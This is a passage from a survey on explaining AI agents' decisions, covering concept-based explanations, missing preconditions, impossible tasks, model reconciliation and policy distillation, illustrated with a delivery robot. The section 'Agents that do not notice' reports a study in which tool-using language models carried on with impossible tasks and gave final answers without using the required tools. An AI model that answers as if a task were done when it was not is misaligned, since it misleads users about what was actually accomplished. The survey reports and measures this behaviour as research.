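- It trains several concept classifiers and asks for labels where they disagree most.

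Each label covers all the concepts in one state, so 300 labels in a game with 12 concepts require 3,600 judgments. The labels in these tests came from the games' code or memory, so no person had to make them.

### Concepts from language models

AI models can now do much of the labeling. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways to get labels from models that handle both images and text: measuring how closely an image matches a concept's description, using an object detector, or asking the model whether the concept holds.

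Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for labels. With these labels, their agents earned 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two simple grid games, but less than 25% in three others that required exact positions or speeds, which are harder to judge from an image than whether a door is open.

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a real robot. A language model suggests concepts for a task, such as "bread inside microwave", and people remove those that are vague, irrelevant or impossible to see. GPT-5.1 then labels images using the remaining concepts, and a small program learns to reproduce the labels. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, uses these labels to choose the robot's next action.

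With information about the current and previous steps, the robot made the right choices through an average of 85% to 95% of the task when putting away groceries, heating bread or preparing a cola, but only 37% when making coffee. When the researchers replaced the yes-or-no labels with scores for how well an image matched a description, performance fell substantially on all four tasks. An image can score well for "bread inside microwave" even when the bread is next to the microwave.

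The concepts also make some mistakes easy to find. In one case, the robot was about to open the microwave when it should have closed it. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. Correcting that value led to the right action without retraining. But Wen and colleagues warn that automatic labels may be unreliable for subtle visual details or complicated spatial relations, and a thin film of water on a floor is a subtle visual detail.

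*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) treats labels from these models as weak evidence and refines them with a small number of human labels. In *CDE*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) also assume that the labels will contain errors. Their agent learns to reproduce the labels during training but doesn't receive them as input. But they use the concepts to guide the agent's exploration, not to explain its choices. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes methods that need no concept labels. These methods are easy to scale up, but a concept that no person has named or checked wouldn't help the porter much.

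A harder problem is that a concept's meaning can change while the agent learns. In *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts definitions of spatial concepts such as "left of", and the agent adjusts them as it plays. Some adjustment is necessary. In the game Kangaroo, the drafts missed that being left of a ladder is useful only on the same platform. In a simplified version of the game, agents that used the drafts unchanged scored about 1,000 points, while those that adjusted them scored about 3,600. The agents completed more goals as their concepts moved further from the drafts.

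The adjustments also introduced errors. Some agents treated the player as "left of" a ladder that was on a different platform. In others, "on ladder" responded too strongly to the top platform, probably because reaching it earned such a large reward. The same could happen to the delivery robot if "wet" came to cover any place where it had lost points in training, and the porter would then misunderstand explanations that used the word. Shindo and colleagues found these errors by plotting where each concept was active on the screen. A porter could check similarly by looking at photographs of floors that the robot classifies as wet.

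## Why a proposed action or task cannot be carried out

A porter who hears about the wet corridor may suggest the service door instead, but the robot can't open it without a card. A smaller penalty for slipping would make the corridor the better route, but no change to the robot's priorities would let it open the door.

Rewards can hide the difference between an impossible action and a poor one. If the training program lets a robot push against a locked door and stay where it is, each push uses up a step, and the robot learns a low Q-value for pushing, as it would for a possible but poor action. Someone therefore has to decide which results count as failures. In Montezuma's Revenge, Sreedharan and colleagues counted an action as failing if it killed the player, made a fatal fall certain, or was meant to move the player but didn't.

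An explainer can show that a proposal is poor by giving one better plan, and that an action is impossible by identifying one requirement that isn't met. To show that a whole task is impossible, the explainer has to show that every way of doing it fails.

### Finding the missing requirement

Sreedharan and colleagues' program starts with the first action that fails in the user's plan. It uses concept classifiers to list the concepts absent from the state where the action fails, any of which could be the missing precondition. It then samples nearby states where the same action succeeds. If a concept is absent from any of these states, the program removes it from the list, because the action can succeed without it.

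Suppose that three concepts are absent when the robot fails to open the service door:

| State | Has a card | Lights on | Full battery | Does the door open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's attempt | No | No | No | No |
| First sample | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second sample | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first sample rules out the battery as the cause, and the second rules out the lights. Only the card is left, so the porter can learn that the door stayed shut because the robot doesn't have one.

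The program names only one missing precondition, even when there are several, because research on explanation suggests that people prefer a selected cause to a full list. A true answer can therefore still waste the porter's time. If someone has also bolted the door, the porter will fetch a card, see the robot fail again and have to ask why again.

Some actions require only one of several conditions to hold. In a third sample, a colleague might be holding the door open for a robot without a card. The program would then strike out "has a card" as well, leaving no candidates, and report that the vocabulary is too small. It could still find the answer if it were given the compound concept "has a card or someone is holding the door". The researchers show that such compound concepts can express any precondition that can be stated logically in terms of the original ones.

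A plan can fail to reach the goal even if every step can be carried out. To cover such plans, the researchers add an imaginary last action that succeeds only in goal states. If the porter's plan leaves the robot one room short, this action fails because its precondition, that the robot is at the destination, is not met.

Sampling states is harder than eliminating concepts. The program reaches nearby states by random actions, and the delivery robot can't pick up a card that way, so the door would never open in these samples. The program couldn't eliminate any of the three concepts, and might wrongly give the lights as the reason. The engineers would have to start some simulations with the robot already carrying a card. The method needs examples in which the action succeeds, and these are easier to get for a switch in a game than for a task no agent has ever completed.

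### How sure the program can be

A concept can also remain a candidate precondition by chance. If the lights are nearly always on, they will probably be on whenever the door opens, even if the door doesn't need them. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate an explanatory confidence, the probability that a concept is a precondition given the samples.

A simple version of the calculation assumes that the classifiers make no mistakes, that the samples are independent, and that each concept starts with a probability of one half. A real precondition is present in every state where the action succeeds. The researchers assume that any other concept is present there as often as everywhere else, in a share *p* of states. It will then be present in all *n* successful samples with probability $p^n$, and Bayes' rule gives

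$$P(\text{precondition}\mid\text{present in all } n \text{ successes})=\frac{1}{1+p^{n}}$$

If the robot has a card in 20% of all sampled states, two door openings with a card are enough for a confidence of 0.96 that opening the door requires one. If the lights are on in 90% of states, ten openings with the lights on give a confidence of only 0.74 that the lights must be on, and it would take about 30 to reach 0.96.

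In one version of Sokoban, the researchers checked their assumption about irrelevant concepts. For every action, such a concept was present about as often in states where the action worked as in all sampled states, with a difference of less than two percentage points. But the assumption could easily fail in a building. If staff use the service door only during working hours, the lights will be on whenever it opens, and the program will overestimate the probability that the lights must be on for the door to open.

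Classifier mistakes are another problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, some misreadings removed the true precondition from the list and left it empty. The tested version therefore lowers a concept's probability after a reading that counts against it, and drops the concept only when its probability falls below 1%. For example, a card detector might miss one card in 50 but never report a card that isn't there. After two correct readings, the card's probability would be 96%. One missed card would cut it to 38%, and two more correct readings would bring it back to 94%.

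A correct explanation can also have low confidence. In one of the four tests with Montezuma's Revenge, the right answer reached only 0.511. The missing concept was so common that its presence in successful states was hardly evidence that the action required it. By the formula above, a concept that holds in 99.95% of states would still have a confidence of only 0.51 after 100 successes. The program chose the right concept anyway, because it had eliminated all the others after around 100 samples. The confidence is calculated for each concept separately, so it doesn't reflect this elimination. The researchers want systems to give only explanations with confidence above some threshold, but a threshold of 0.9 would have withheld the right answer in all four tests.

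### A test with a puzzle game

Sreedharan and colleagues also tested whether telling people about a missing precondition helps them understand a task. Graduate students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push the box. They had three minutes, and the fastest players earned a bonus. If they pushed the box with the switch off, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group read which precondition was missing. The other group saw a saliency map and read that an AI agent would focus on the highlighted parts, which included the switch.

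| | Missing precondition | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| People | 23 | 25 |
| Average time to finish | 44 seconds | 134 seconds |
| Average number of steps | 36 | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. This is better evidence than a survey of preferences, because the players had to use what they had learned. However, the switch was the main thing they had to discover, so naming it nearly gave them the solution. The map showed what an agent would attend to but didn't explain why a push failed. Also, no group learned only that the push had failed, so some of the difference may come from the maps being confusing.

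The researchers discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those participants hadn't reported looking at the explanation. That makes sense for a test of how explanations affect people who read them. But if people ignored one kind of explanation more often than the other, the two remaining groups may not have been alike.

### When the whole task is impossible

The porter may ask for a result, such as getting a parcel into the archive, without proposing any actions. If the archive's only door also needs a card, the robot has no plan, so the program has no failed action to examine. Most research on this problem comes from automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions using an explicit model of what each action requires and changes.

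Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, give the example of a customer who wants one taxi for herself and three friends, but the booking system refuses and offers two. Their method looks for a subgoal that every solution would need but that the system can't reach. In this case, the subgoal is having three passengers in the taxi, because a new city rule allows only two. The researchers chose subgoals because people tend to break tasks down into them.

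An impossible task has no solutions to take subgoals from, so the program first makes the task easier by ignoring some of the facts. Ignoring a fact, such as which doors need a card, can remove obstacles but never adds any. If a task is impossible even in the simplified model, it must therefore be impossible in the full one. For the archive, the method would work like this:

1. The program finds the simplest model in which the task is still impossible. A map of the rooms and doors plus the rule about cards is enough, so the explanation can leave out wet floors and batteries.
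2. It simplifies the model one step further, which makes the task possible. Without the rule about cards, the robot could drive straight in.
3. It lists the subgoals that every plan in this easier model must reach, in order. The robot must collect the parcel, get to the archive door and get inside.
4. It brings back the rule about cards and looks for the first subgoal that the robot can't reach after the earlier ones, which is getting inside.

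The porter then learns that the archive door needs a card and that the robot can't get inside without one.

Without information about what the porter already knows, the program can assume the porter knows as little as possible, because an explanation that is enough for someone who knows little is also enough for someone who knows more. In tests on five standard planning problems, this made the explanations hardly any longer. The average time to produce one ranged from less than a second to about six minutes. A more serious limitation is that the method assumes that users have overlooked facts, not that they believe false ones. It can't account for a porter who wrongly thinks that the robot received a card yesterday.

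Users can also restrict the solution, for example by asking for a delivery that avoids the corridor. The program adds the restriction to the task and proceeds as before. A foil that specifies every action is a restriction that allows only one plan. The researchers suggest that people may find it easier to state a restriction than to work out a complete plan.

In two surveys, people read a dialogue about moving a package and chose the best explanation of why a request was impossible. In the first, with 39 valid responses, 95% preferred an explanation that named the unreachable subgoal to a list of three failed plans. In the second, with 60, 75% preferred an explanation that included the subgoal to one that only described a single failed plan. The second result is weaker than it looks because two of the three options included the subgoal, so random choice would have given 67%. The most popular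 option, at 44%, was the subgoal together with an example of a failed plan.

### Finding no plan does not prove there is none

When a planner finds no plan, the task may be impossible, or the planner may have failed to find a plan that exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) discusses this problem for hybrid systems, which combine discrete choices, such as which room to enter next, with quantities that change continuously, such as battery charge. No program can determine in every such case whether a plan exists, so Sarwar uses a separate check that can prove that no plan exists within set limits.

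A reinforcement learning agent's failure to complete a task doesn't prove that the task is impossible. If a robot never got into an archive during training, it may not have explored enough. A local symbolic model can't prove that the archive is unreachable either, because it covers only states near the agent's plan and the foil (the alternative the user proposed), and there may be another way in outside that area. It is therefore safer to explain why one action failed than to tell the user that the whole task is impossible.

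### Changes that would make the task possible

In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) look for changes to the task that would let a planner find a solution. They call these changes excuses. In the archive example, the excuse is to give the robot a card, which would let it make the delivery. This is a counterfactual explanation that the porter can act on. An excuse must include every change needed. If the archive door were also bolted, the precondition search could stop at the missing card, but the excuse would have to include unbolting the door.

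Excuses can also reveal mistakes in the system's information. Göbelbecker and colleagues point out that a planner may fail because its description of the task is incomplete or incorrect. If the excuse is a missing card and the porter can see a card on the robot's tray, the robot's records are probably wrong.

Some changes would be useless as excuses, such as telling the porter that the task would be possible if the parcel were already in the archive. Sreedharan and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2019, that an excuse doesn't explain intuitively why the task is impossible. Such an explanation matters to someone who wants to understand how the building works, but a porter who only wants the parcel delivered may be satisfied with the excuse.

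### Places that every route must pass

*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (Sarwar and Ray, 2025) applies the idea of necessary subgoals to tasks that involve quantities such as battery charge. In its main example, a planetary rover has to collect soil and rock samples on a 25-cell grid and then reach its base. The rover starts with 10 units of charge and uses 1 unit in an ordinary cell, 2 where it takes a sample and 3 on a slope.

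The program first ignores the battery and lists every route up to a maximum length. It then finds the waypoints, which are the longest sequence of cells that all the routes visit in the same order. Finally, it takes the battery into account and tests the waypoints one by one until it reaches one that the rover can't get to. In the example this is cell 13, which comes straight after two slopes. The six cells before it would use 11 units, one more than the rover has.

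However, the explanation consists only of cell 13. An engineer, the kind of reader Sarwar and Ray have in mind, can work out from the slopes that the battery is too small. A porter might not, and would be better off with an excuse, such as needing one more unit of charge.

The waypoints also depend on the maximum route length. In a warehouse with 36 cells, two of the six waypoints stopped being necessary when the researchers raised the limit from 12 moves to 17, because longer routes could go around them. For the rover, raising the limit from 12 to 20 increased the number of routes from 3 to 34,361, although the program still took less than four seconds. In two of the six kinds of problem they tested, the routes had only the start and the goal in common, so the explanation was only that the system couldn't reach the goal, which the user already knew. This could easily happen in an open building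 with many ways around. Sarwar and Ray did not test their explanations on users.

### Goals that conflict

Sometimes a system can achieve each goal separately but not all of them together. The porter might ask the robot to deliver one parcel to the laboratory by nine, deliver another to the office by nine, and stay off wet floors. The robot may be able to meet any two of these goals but not all three. If the porter asks why it can't make both deliveries on time, the explanation is that it would have to cross a wet floor to do so.

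Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, let people explore such conflicts by talking to a language model. Their explanations use two kinds of sets:

- A minimal unsolvable subset is a group of goals that the system can't achieve together, although it could if the user dropped any one of them.
- A minimal correction set is a group of goals that the user can drop to make the rest possible, with no goal dropped unnecessarily.

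In one example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so they form an unsolvable subset, and dropping either one is a correction. A correction has to remove at least one goal from every unsolvable subset. If the match also clashed with the shopping, the parent could drop the match alone, or drop both dinner and the shopping.

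Ordinary planning algorithms calculate these sets. The language model interprets the user's question, puts the result into a normal sentence and suggests further questions, because people in a pilot study often struggled to think of their own. Users can ask why a goal isn't part of the plan, what would happen if they insisted on it, or how they could achieve it. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time for dinner, the answer is to cancel the match.

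In a test of the system, 131 people had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. Each of the 19 possible activities was worth points, and there were 224 conflicts among them. Sixty-six people could chat with the language model, while 65 chose questions from a fixed list and received answers from templates. The chat group scored an average of 20.8 points out of a possible 27 and the template group scored 20.5, which was not a statistically significant difference. However, the chat group rated the explanations significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier.

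People who asked more questions tended to score higher in the chat group, but not in the template group. Using the chat more may have raised their scores, but people who ask many questions may also simply try harder. The study had no group without explanations because an earlier study had already found that explanations of goal conflicts help.

A chat also gives the system more chances to make mistakes. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. They didn't measure how accurately it summarised the conflicts in its answers, although a wrong summary could make a possible plan look impossible.

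### Agents that do not notice

All of these explanations depend on the system recognising that something is impossible. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested this for language models that use tools, such as a payment program, to carry out tasks. If the payment tool isn't available, the agent should stop and tell the user that it can't make the payment.

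To create impossible tasks, the researchers had three models complete ordinary tasks, recorded which tools they used, and removed the critical ones, meaning those used in every successful run. The precondition search similarly keeps only the concepts present in every success. Both methods may miss another way to succeed that none of the runs used. Two people checked 283 of the 1,036 tasks and confirmed that 94.7% of those were impossible. The rest could have been completed with another tool.

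Nine models then had to judge whether each task was possible before starting, and to stop if it wasn't. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, continued with 23.5% of the impossible tasks on average. The worst, a small open model called Qwen3.5-9B, continued with 73.9%. Impossible tasks from a test of customer service for shops and airlines were especially hard to recognize, and one model continued with 99.1% of them. Depending on the model, a failed attempt used 2.3 to 5 times as much text as stopping early.

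The researchers examined 100 cases in which a model had continued, and in 91 it had given a final answer without using any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from the public tests that the tasks came from. Whatever the cause, the user would receive an answer with no sign that anything was missing.

Having one model plan the task and another carry it out helped a great deal. All eight pairs tested did better than GPT-5.5 alone, continuing with between 2.6% and 19.6% of the impossible tasks. Qwen3.5-122B, the planner in the best pair, had continued with 57.8% of them when it worked alone. Cheng and colleagues think planning helps because the planner has to list what the task requires before anything happens, which makes a missing tool easier to notice. A low rate is only good if the pair still does the tasks that are possible, since a system that refused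 everything would score 0%.

The test also measured only whether a model stopped, not whether it gave the right reason. Some models did name what was missing, such as a tool for generating a certain kind of identifier. This helps the person who asked because it indicates what the agent would need.

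## Correcting what the user believes about the task

Model reconciliation assumes that a user is puzzled by a decision because some of their beliefs about the task are wrong or missing, and it explains the decision by correcting those beliefs. For example, a porter who asks why the agent didn't use the service door probably doesn't know that the door needs a card, so the explanation would tell them.

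Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced the approach in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). They criticise earlier planning programs for justifying plans only in terms of the program's own model of the task, a practice they call a "soliloquy". They argue that if a plan really is the best one, anyone with the same information and planning ability would have chosen it too, and would need no explanation. If the plan puzzles a user with that ability, their information must differ from the system's, and the system should explain that difference. This also gives the system a principled way to keep explanations short, because it can leave out whatever the user already knows, whereas reward bars look the same to every porter.

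### The smallest correction that is enough

The method compares the agent's model of the task, $M^R$, with the user's, $M^H$. Each model describes the starting situation, the goal, and every action's preconditions, effects and cost. A program breaks both models into simple statements, such as "the corridor is wet" or "opening the service door requires a card", and collects the differences in a set Δ.

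The system could tell the user about every difference, but most may have nothing to do with the decision. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore look for the minimally complete explanation, the smallest set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$ after which the agent's plan $\pi^*$ looks at least as good as any other:

$$\min_{\mathcal{E}\subseteq\Delta}|\mathcal{E}|\quad\text{such that}\quad C(\pi^{*},M^{H}+\mathcal{E})=C^{*}(M^{H}+\mathcal{E})$$

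Here $M^H+\mathcal{E}$ is the user's model after the corrections, $C(\pi^*,\cdot)$ is the cost of the agent's plan in that model, and $C^*$ is the lowest cost of any plan. The program starts from the user's model and tries small sets of corrections before larger ones. Every correction must agree with the agent's model. The researchers note that without this rule, a system could deceive users with convenient falsehoods.

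Suppose a porter thinks that the corridor is dry and that the service door needs no card. All three routes end in the same delivery, so it is enough to compare their costs, again charging the risk of a slip at 4:

| What the porter has learned | Long way | Corridor | Service door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| The corridor is wet | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| The door needs a card | 7 | 4 | Impossible |
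| Both facts | 7 | 8 | Impossible |

This porter needs to know about both the card and the wet floor before the long way looks best. A porter who already knows about the card needs to be told only about the wet floor.

The definition compares the agent's plan with every alternative, even if the user asked about only one. If the porter with two false beliefs asks only "why not the corridor?", the explanation need only mention the wet floor, which makes the corridor a worse route than the long way. A follow-up by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, points out that a known foil can shorten explanations in this way. But the porter still thinks the door needs no card, and may soon ask about that too.

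A robot could also avoid explaining itself by doing what people expect. In the follow-up's simulated rescue tasks, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that already looked best to the user needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16.

### Corrections that later facts can undo

A minimally complete explanation leaves some of the user's false beliefs in place, and correcting one of them later can make the decision look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. A user who knows neither requirement sees the robot tuck in its arm and wonders why it didn't just drive off. Telling the user that the robot can't move until its arm is tucked in is enough to explain the plan. But if the user later learns that the robot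 must also crouch, the same plan seems to skip a step, because the user doesn't know that tucking in the arm also makes the robot crouch.

An explanation is monotonic if no further correction can undo it. The shortest monotonic explanation for Fetch is that the robot must crouch before moving and that tucking in its arm makes it crouch. It can leave out the rule that the arm must be tucked in, because the plan looks as good as any other to the user with or without that rule.

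In tests on standard planning problems, the researchers removed parts of the user's model at random. In two of the three kinds of problem, the user's model had ten errors, and correcting one to three of them was enough. In the third, the program had to correct four or five of the five errors. Monotonic explanations were at most three corrections longer, but finding one could take about an hour. Even minimally complete explanations can be slow to find. For one problem, the search took 18 seconds when the user's model had three errors and almost two hours when it had ten.

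### How people use corrections

The 2018 follow-up tested the idea on people, mostly students. In the first experiment, 22 participants explained a robot's route to a teammate with an outdated map by marking changes on that map. Those with no instruction to be brief mostly marked every difference, while those who had to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimally complete explanations. The definition therefore matches what people do when they try to be brief.

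In the second experiment, 27 people judged whether a robot's route was the best one, and could give up a few points to see corrections to their own map. Those who asked for corrections usually judged the route correctly, but no group received another kind of explanation for comparison. When the route was already the best one on their own map, people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The researchers attributed this partly to the scoring, which penalized wrong answers, and partly to the difficulty of working out the best route. That difficulty is a problem for the theory, which assumes that a user with the right facts will see that the plan is best.

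The theory also assumes that users change only the beliefs that the system corrects. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) gave people an explanation from a source described as trustworthy and asked how they would revise a set of conflicting statements. In 86% of 413 responses, they changed a general if-then rule or more than two statements, although changing particular facts would have been enough. A porter who hears that the corridor is wet might decide that the robot can't cope with water at all. Several explanations may also be equally small, and according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users don't value them equally.

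Sometimes the user and the robot disagree about priorities rather than facts. A porter may know all about the water and the card but think that a slip matters less than a late parcel. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) notes that preferences could count as part of the model. The porter would then learn how heavily the robot weighs slips, which explains its choice but doesn't show that the porter is wrong to weigh them differently.

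### When the user's beliefs are unknown

To correct a user's beliefs, the original method assumes that the system already knows them. It also assumes that each action has only one possible result, as *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) points out, so the table above replaces the chance of a slip with its average cost. The approach that learns symbolic models from concepts avoids the first assumption by treating the user's model as empty.

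Another option is an explanation that works for every set of beliefs the user might have. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, call this a conformant explanation. In their example, a rescue robot is unsure about four of its commander's beliefs, which makes sixteen possible models. The program builds only two models, one in which everything uncertain makes the task easier and one in which it all makes the task harder. If the robot's plan is the best one in the easy model and still works in the hard one, it is the best plan in all sixteen.

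Conformant explanations can include things the user already knows. For example, one of the three parts of the rescue robot's explanation was that it needs its hands to clear rubble, which the commander already knew. Sreedharan and colleagues measure an explanation's robustness as the probability that it is enough for the actual user. If there is a 90% chance that the porter knows about the card, mentioning only the wet floor has a robustness of 0.9, and adding the card raises it to 1. The system can also ask the porter about the card first and mention it only if necessary. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) argues that when there are many possible user models, the system has to ask a lot of questions or give a lot of information. Its method instead trains a stand-in for the user's model that predicts what effect an explanation will have.

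A system can also discover the user's beliefs through conversation. *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022) describes a method in which the robot presents its plan and the user can reply with one they think is better. The robot then points out what is wrong with the user's plan, and they continue until the user accepts the robot's. The porter might propose the service door, learn about the card, propose the corridor, learn about the wet floor, and then agree to the long way. Each proposal reveals a false belief, so the system doesn't need to guess what the porter believes.

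Agreement doesn't prove that the two models match, though. In one of Ho and Tran's examples, the user learns two missing rules about moving blocks and accepts the robot's four-step plan, but still has a false belief about how to unstack blocks. This belief doesn't affect the task, so the robot can't detect it, but a later task reveals it. The method also assumes that both sides are truthful, never misunderstand each other and use the same vocabulary. In Ho and Tran's system, a program plays the user.

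*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* instead treats the user's question as an extra constraint on the task. If the porter asks "why not the corridor?", the planner has to find a plan that uses the corridor, and the porter can compare that plan with the original. This method doesn't require an estimate of what the porter believes, but it doesn't identify the false belief behind the question.

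### Changing the environment until the user is right

All of these methods were designed for planners with an explicit model of the task, which a reinforcement learning agent may not have. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022) therefore change the agent's environment until the agent does what the user expected, rather than changing the user's model until the agent's behaviour looks right. They need to know only what the user expected the agent to do in some situations, not the user's beliefs.

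In the main example, a user expects a taxi to drive straight to a passenger, but it goes to a fuel station first. The program lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, but it still goes to the fuel station. The program then lets the taxi drive without fuel and retrains it again, and this time it heads for the passenger. The explanation is that the user may not have known that the taxi needs fuel. For the delivery robot, the program might remove the risk of slipping and find that the retrained robot takes the corridor.

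Many changes could produce the expected behaviour, so the program looks for the smallest set, counting each altered rule or variable as one change. The researchers allowed up to three changes and tested the method in 12 environments, where an agent trained for at least 600,000 episodes. Reusing what the agent had already learned and testing changes in groups made the search up to seven times faster. In the hardest environment with a single agent, this faster version reproduced 84% of the expected behaviour. The users were simulated, and the researchers left it to others to put the changes into ordinary language.

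Retraining can also produce a wrong explanation, because the retrained agent is not the one the user asked about. If the delivery robot avoids the corridor because of its grey tiles, a robot retrained in a dry building might never learn to avoid those tiles. It would then take the corridor, and the program would wrongly identify the wet floor as the reason the original robot avoided it.

### People who do not reason from a model

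Correcting a user's belief about the task helps only if they use that belief to work out what the agent should do. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that people often don't reason this way. Its 147 participants saw examples of an agent's decisions and then predicted nine others. Some saw examples chosen for people who copy the agent's action from similar situations, and others saw examples chosen for people who infer the agent's goals and deduce its action from them. In one task the agent treated simulated HIV patients, with the disease and drugs disguised, and in the other it crossed a grid of coloured tiles.

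| | HIV treatment | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Said they copied from similar situations | 78% | 15% |
| Said they inferred goals | One person | 27% |
| Accuracy with examples chosen for copying | 45% | 38% |
| Accuracy with examples chosen for inferring goals | 33% | 37% |
| Accuracy of guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the treatment task, the examples chosen for copying led to significantly better predictions, as one would expect if most people were copying. In the grid task, the choice of examples made no significant difference. People there who said they had inferred goals were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who said they had copied. That comparison covers only 31 people, because most descriptions of how people approached the grid task were too vague to classify.

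Lage and colleagues suspect that people copy more in unfamiliar tasks. They tested examples, not corrections, but if they are right, model reconciliation should work better for a porter who knows the building than for a newcomer, who may learn more from seeing what the robot does at several wet floors.

### Language models and beliefs that nobody can check

Language models make it easier to infer a user's false belief from an ordinary question. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built such a system for a wheelchair with a robotic arm. If a user asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup", a language model checks the following:

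1. Is a cup like this in the robot's database of known objects?
2. Can the robot in fact grasp it now, so that there is no disagreement?
3. Has the robot detected the cup in the current scene?
4. Is a missing precondition blocking the action, or has the robot never learned it?

The system bases its explanation on the first check that reveals a difference. It does not need a complete model of the user's beliefs, because it only looks for the belief that prompted the question.

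The user can also correct the robot. If the robot wrongly reports that a microwave is closed, the user can object, and the system changes its record. This is useful when the robot's sensors have failed, but risky when the user is wrong. For example, a delivery robot might slip if it accepted a porter's mistaken claim that the floor was dry.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 situations, three times each. It was right every time about objects the robot hadn't detected, but only 79% of the time about missing preconditions. Many of those mistakes came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, the robot had stored a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes took it for an IKEA bag. A short dictionary of such names raised accuracy on missing preconditions to 92%. Suggestions for fixing the problem, such as moving the wheelchair for a better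 view, were right 78% of the time. The researchers have not yet tested the system in a user study.

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, go further by not assuming that either the person or the robot starts with a complete model. When the person objects or does something unexpected, a language model works out which of them is missing a fact. If it is the person, the robot supplies the fact and asks them to repeat it. The researchers propose an experiment about hosting a dinner party but report no results.

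Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, object to modelling the user's beliefs when one worker hands an unfinished task to another. Nobody may know who will take over when the report is written, so nobody can ask what that person knows, and any model of their beliefs would be an "unverifiable estimate". Bishop and colleagues instead compare the system's records with the first worker's notes. Their program tracks the source of each fact, flags contradictions and removes outdated information before a language model writes the report. On 13 unfinished tasks, these reports contained substantially less misinformation than those from a language model that received the same material directly, but no one used the reports to take over a task.

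The objection is strong for handovers but weaker for the porter, who is present and has just asked a question that suggests a false belief. The robot can ask what the porter thinks about the floor, or have them repeat the explanation, as Moorman and colleagues suggest. These checks are imperfect, because a person can repeat a sentence without changing their mind. But the alternative is also incomplete, because Bishop and colleagues can check whether each statement in a report is true, but not whether the reader already knew it.

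## Simplified copies of the policy and explanations written by language models

Most of the methods so far start from one decision or one request. Suppose a building manager has to decide whether the delivery robot may work unsupervised at night. The manager has no particular trip in mind, and so no foil. Asking "why not the corridor?" at every junction would take a long time and could still miss the one where the robot does something dangerous. The manager needs the robot's whole policy in a readable form.

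The best argument for making a simplified copy of a robot's policy is that a reader can use it to predict what the robot will do in situations nobody has asked about, and a program can check it for faults. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, adds that people can run and edit a copy written as a program, which they can't do with a saliency map. If engineers install the copy in the robot in place of the original neural network, the explanation is certain to match the agent, because they are the same program.

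### The robot's policy as a tree

If every wet stretch carries the same 50% chance of a slip, a decision tree with two questions describes how the delivery robot chooses a route:

- Does the shortest route open to the robot cross a wet stretch?
  - No: take the shortest route.
  - Yes: does the detour add fewer than four moves?
    - Yes: take the detour.
    - No: cross the wet stretch.

The manager can see at once from the tree that the robot sometimes crosses wet floors, which a porter who hears only "the corridor is wet" would not learn. But the tree doesn't include slips, so it shows the robot's rule without the reason for it.

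The tree is this short only because all the wet stretches are alike. If the chance of a slip is *p*, the robot crosses when 8*p* is less than the number of extra moves in the detour. A tree that compares one quantity at a time with a fixed number needs a separate threshold for each detour length, such as 12.5% for one extra move, 25% for two and 37.5% for three. More generally, Garrido-Merchán proves that when the choice depends on a weighted sum of *d* measurements, and the rules divide each measurement into *B* steps, the number of rules grows in proportion to $B^{d-1}$. With ten steps, going from two measurements to six multiplies the number of rules by 10,000.

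### Copying a policy into a tree

Nobody has to write the tree by hand. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe a method called VIPER that copies a trained agent's policy:

1. The agent carries out its task, and the program records each state with the action the agent chose.
2. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to these examples.
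3. The tree now carries out the task. The program records the states it gets into and labels each one with the action the agent would have taken there.
4. The program adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new tree and returns to step 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

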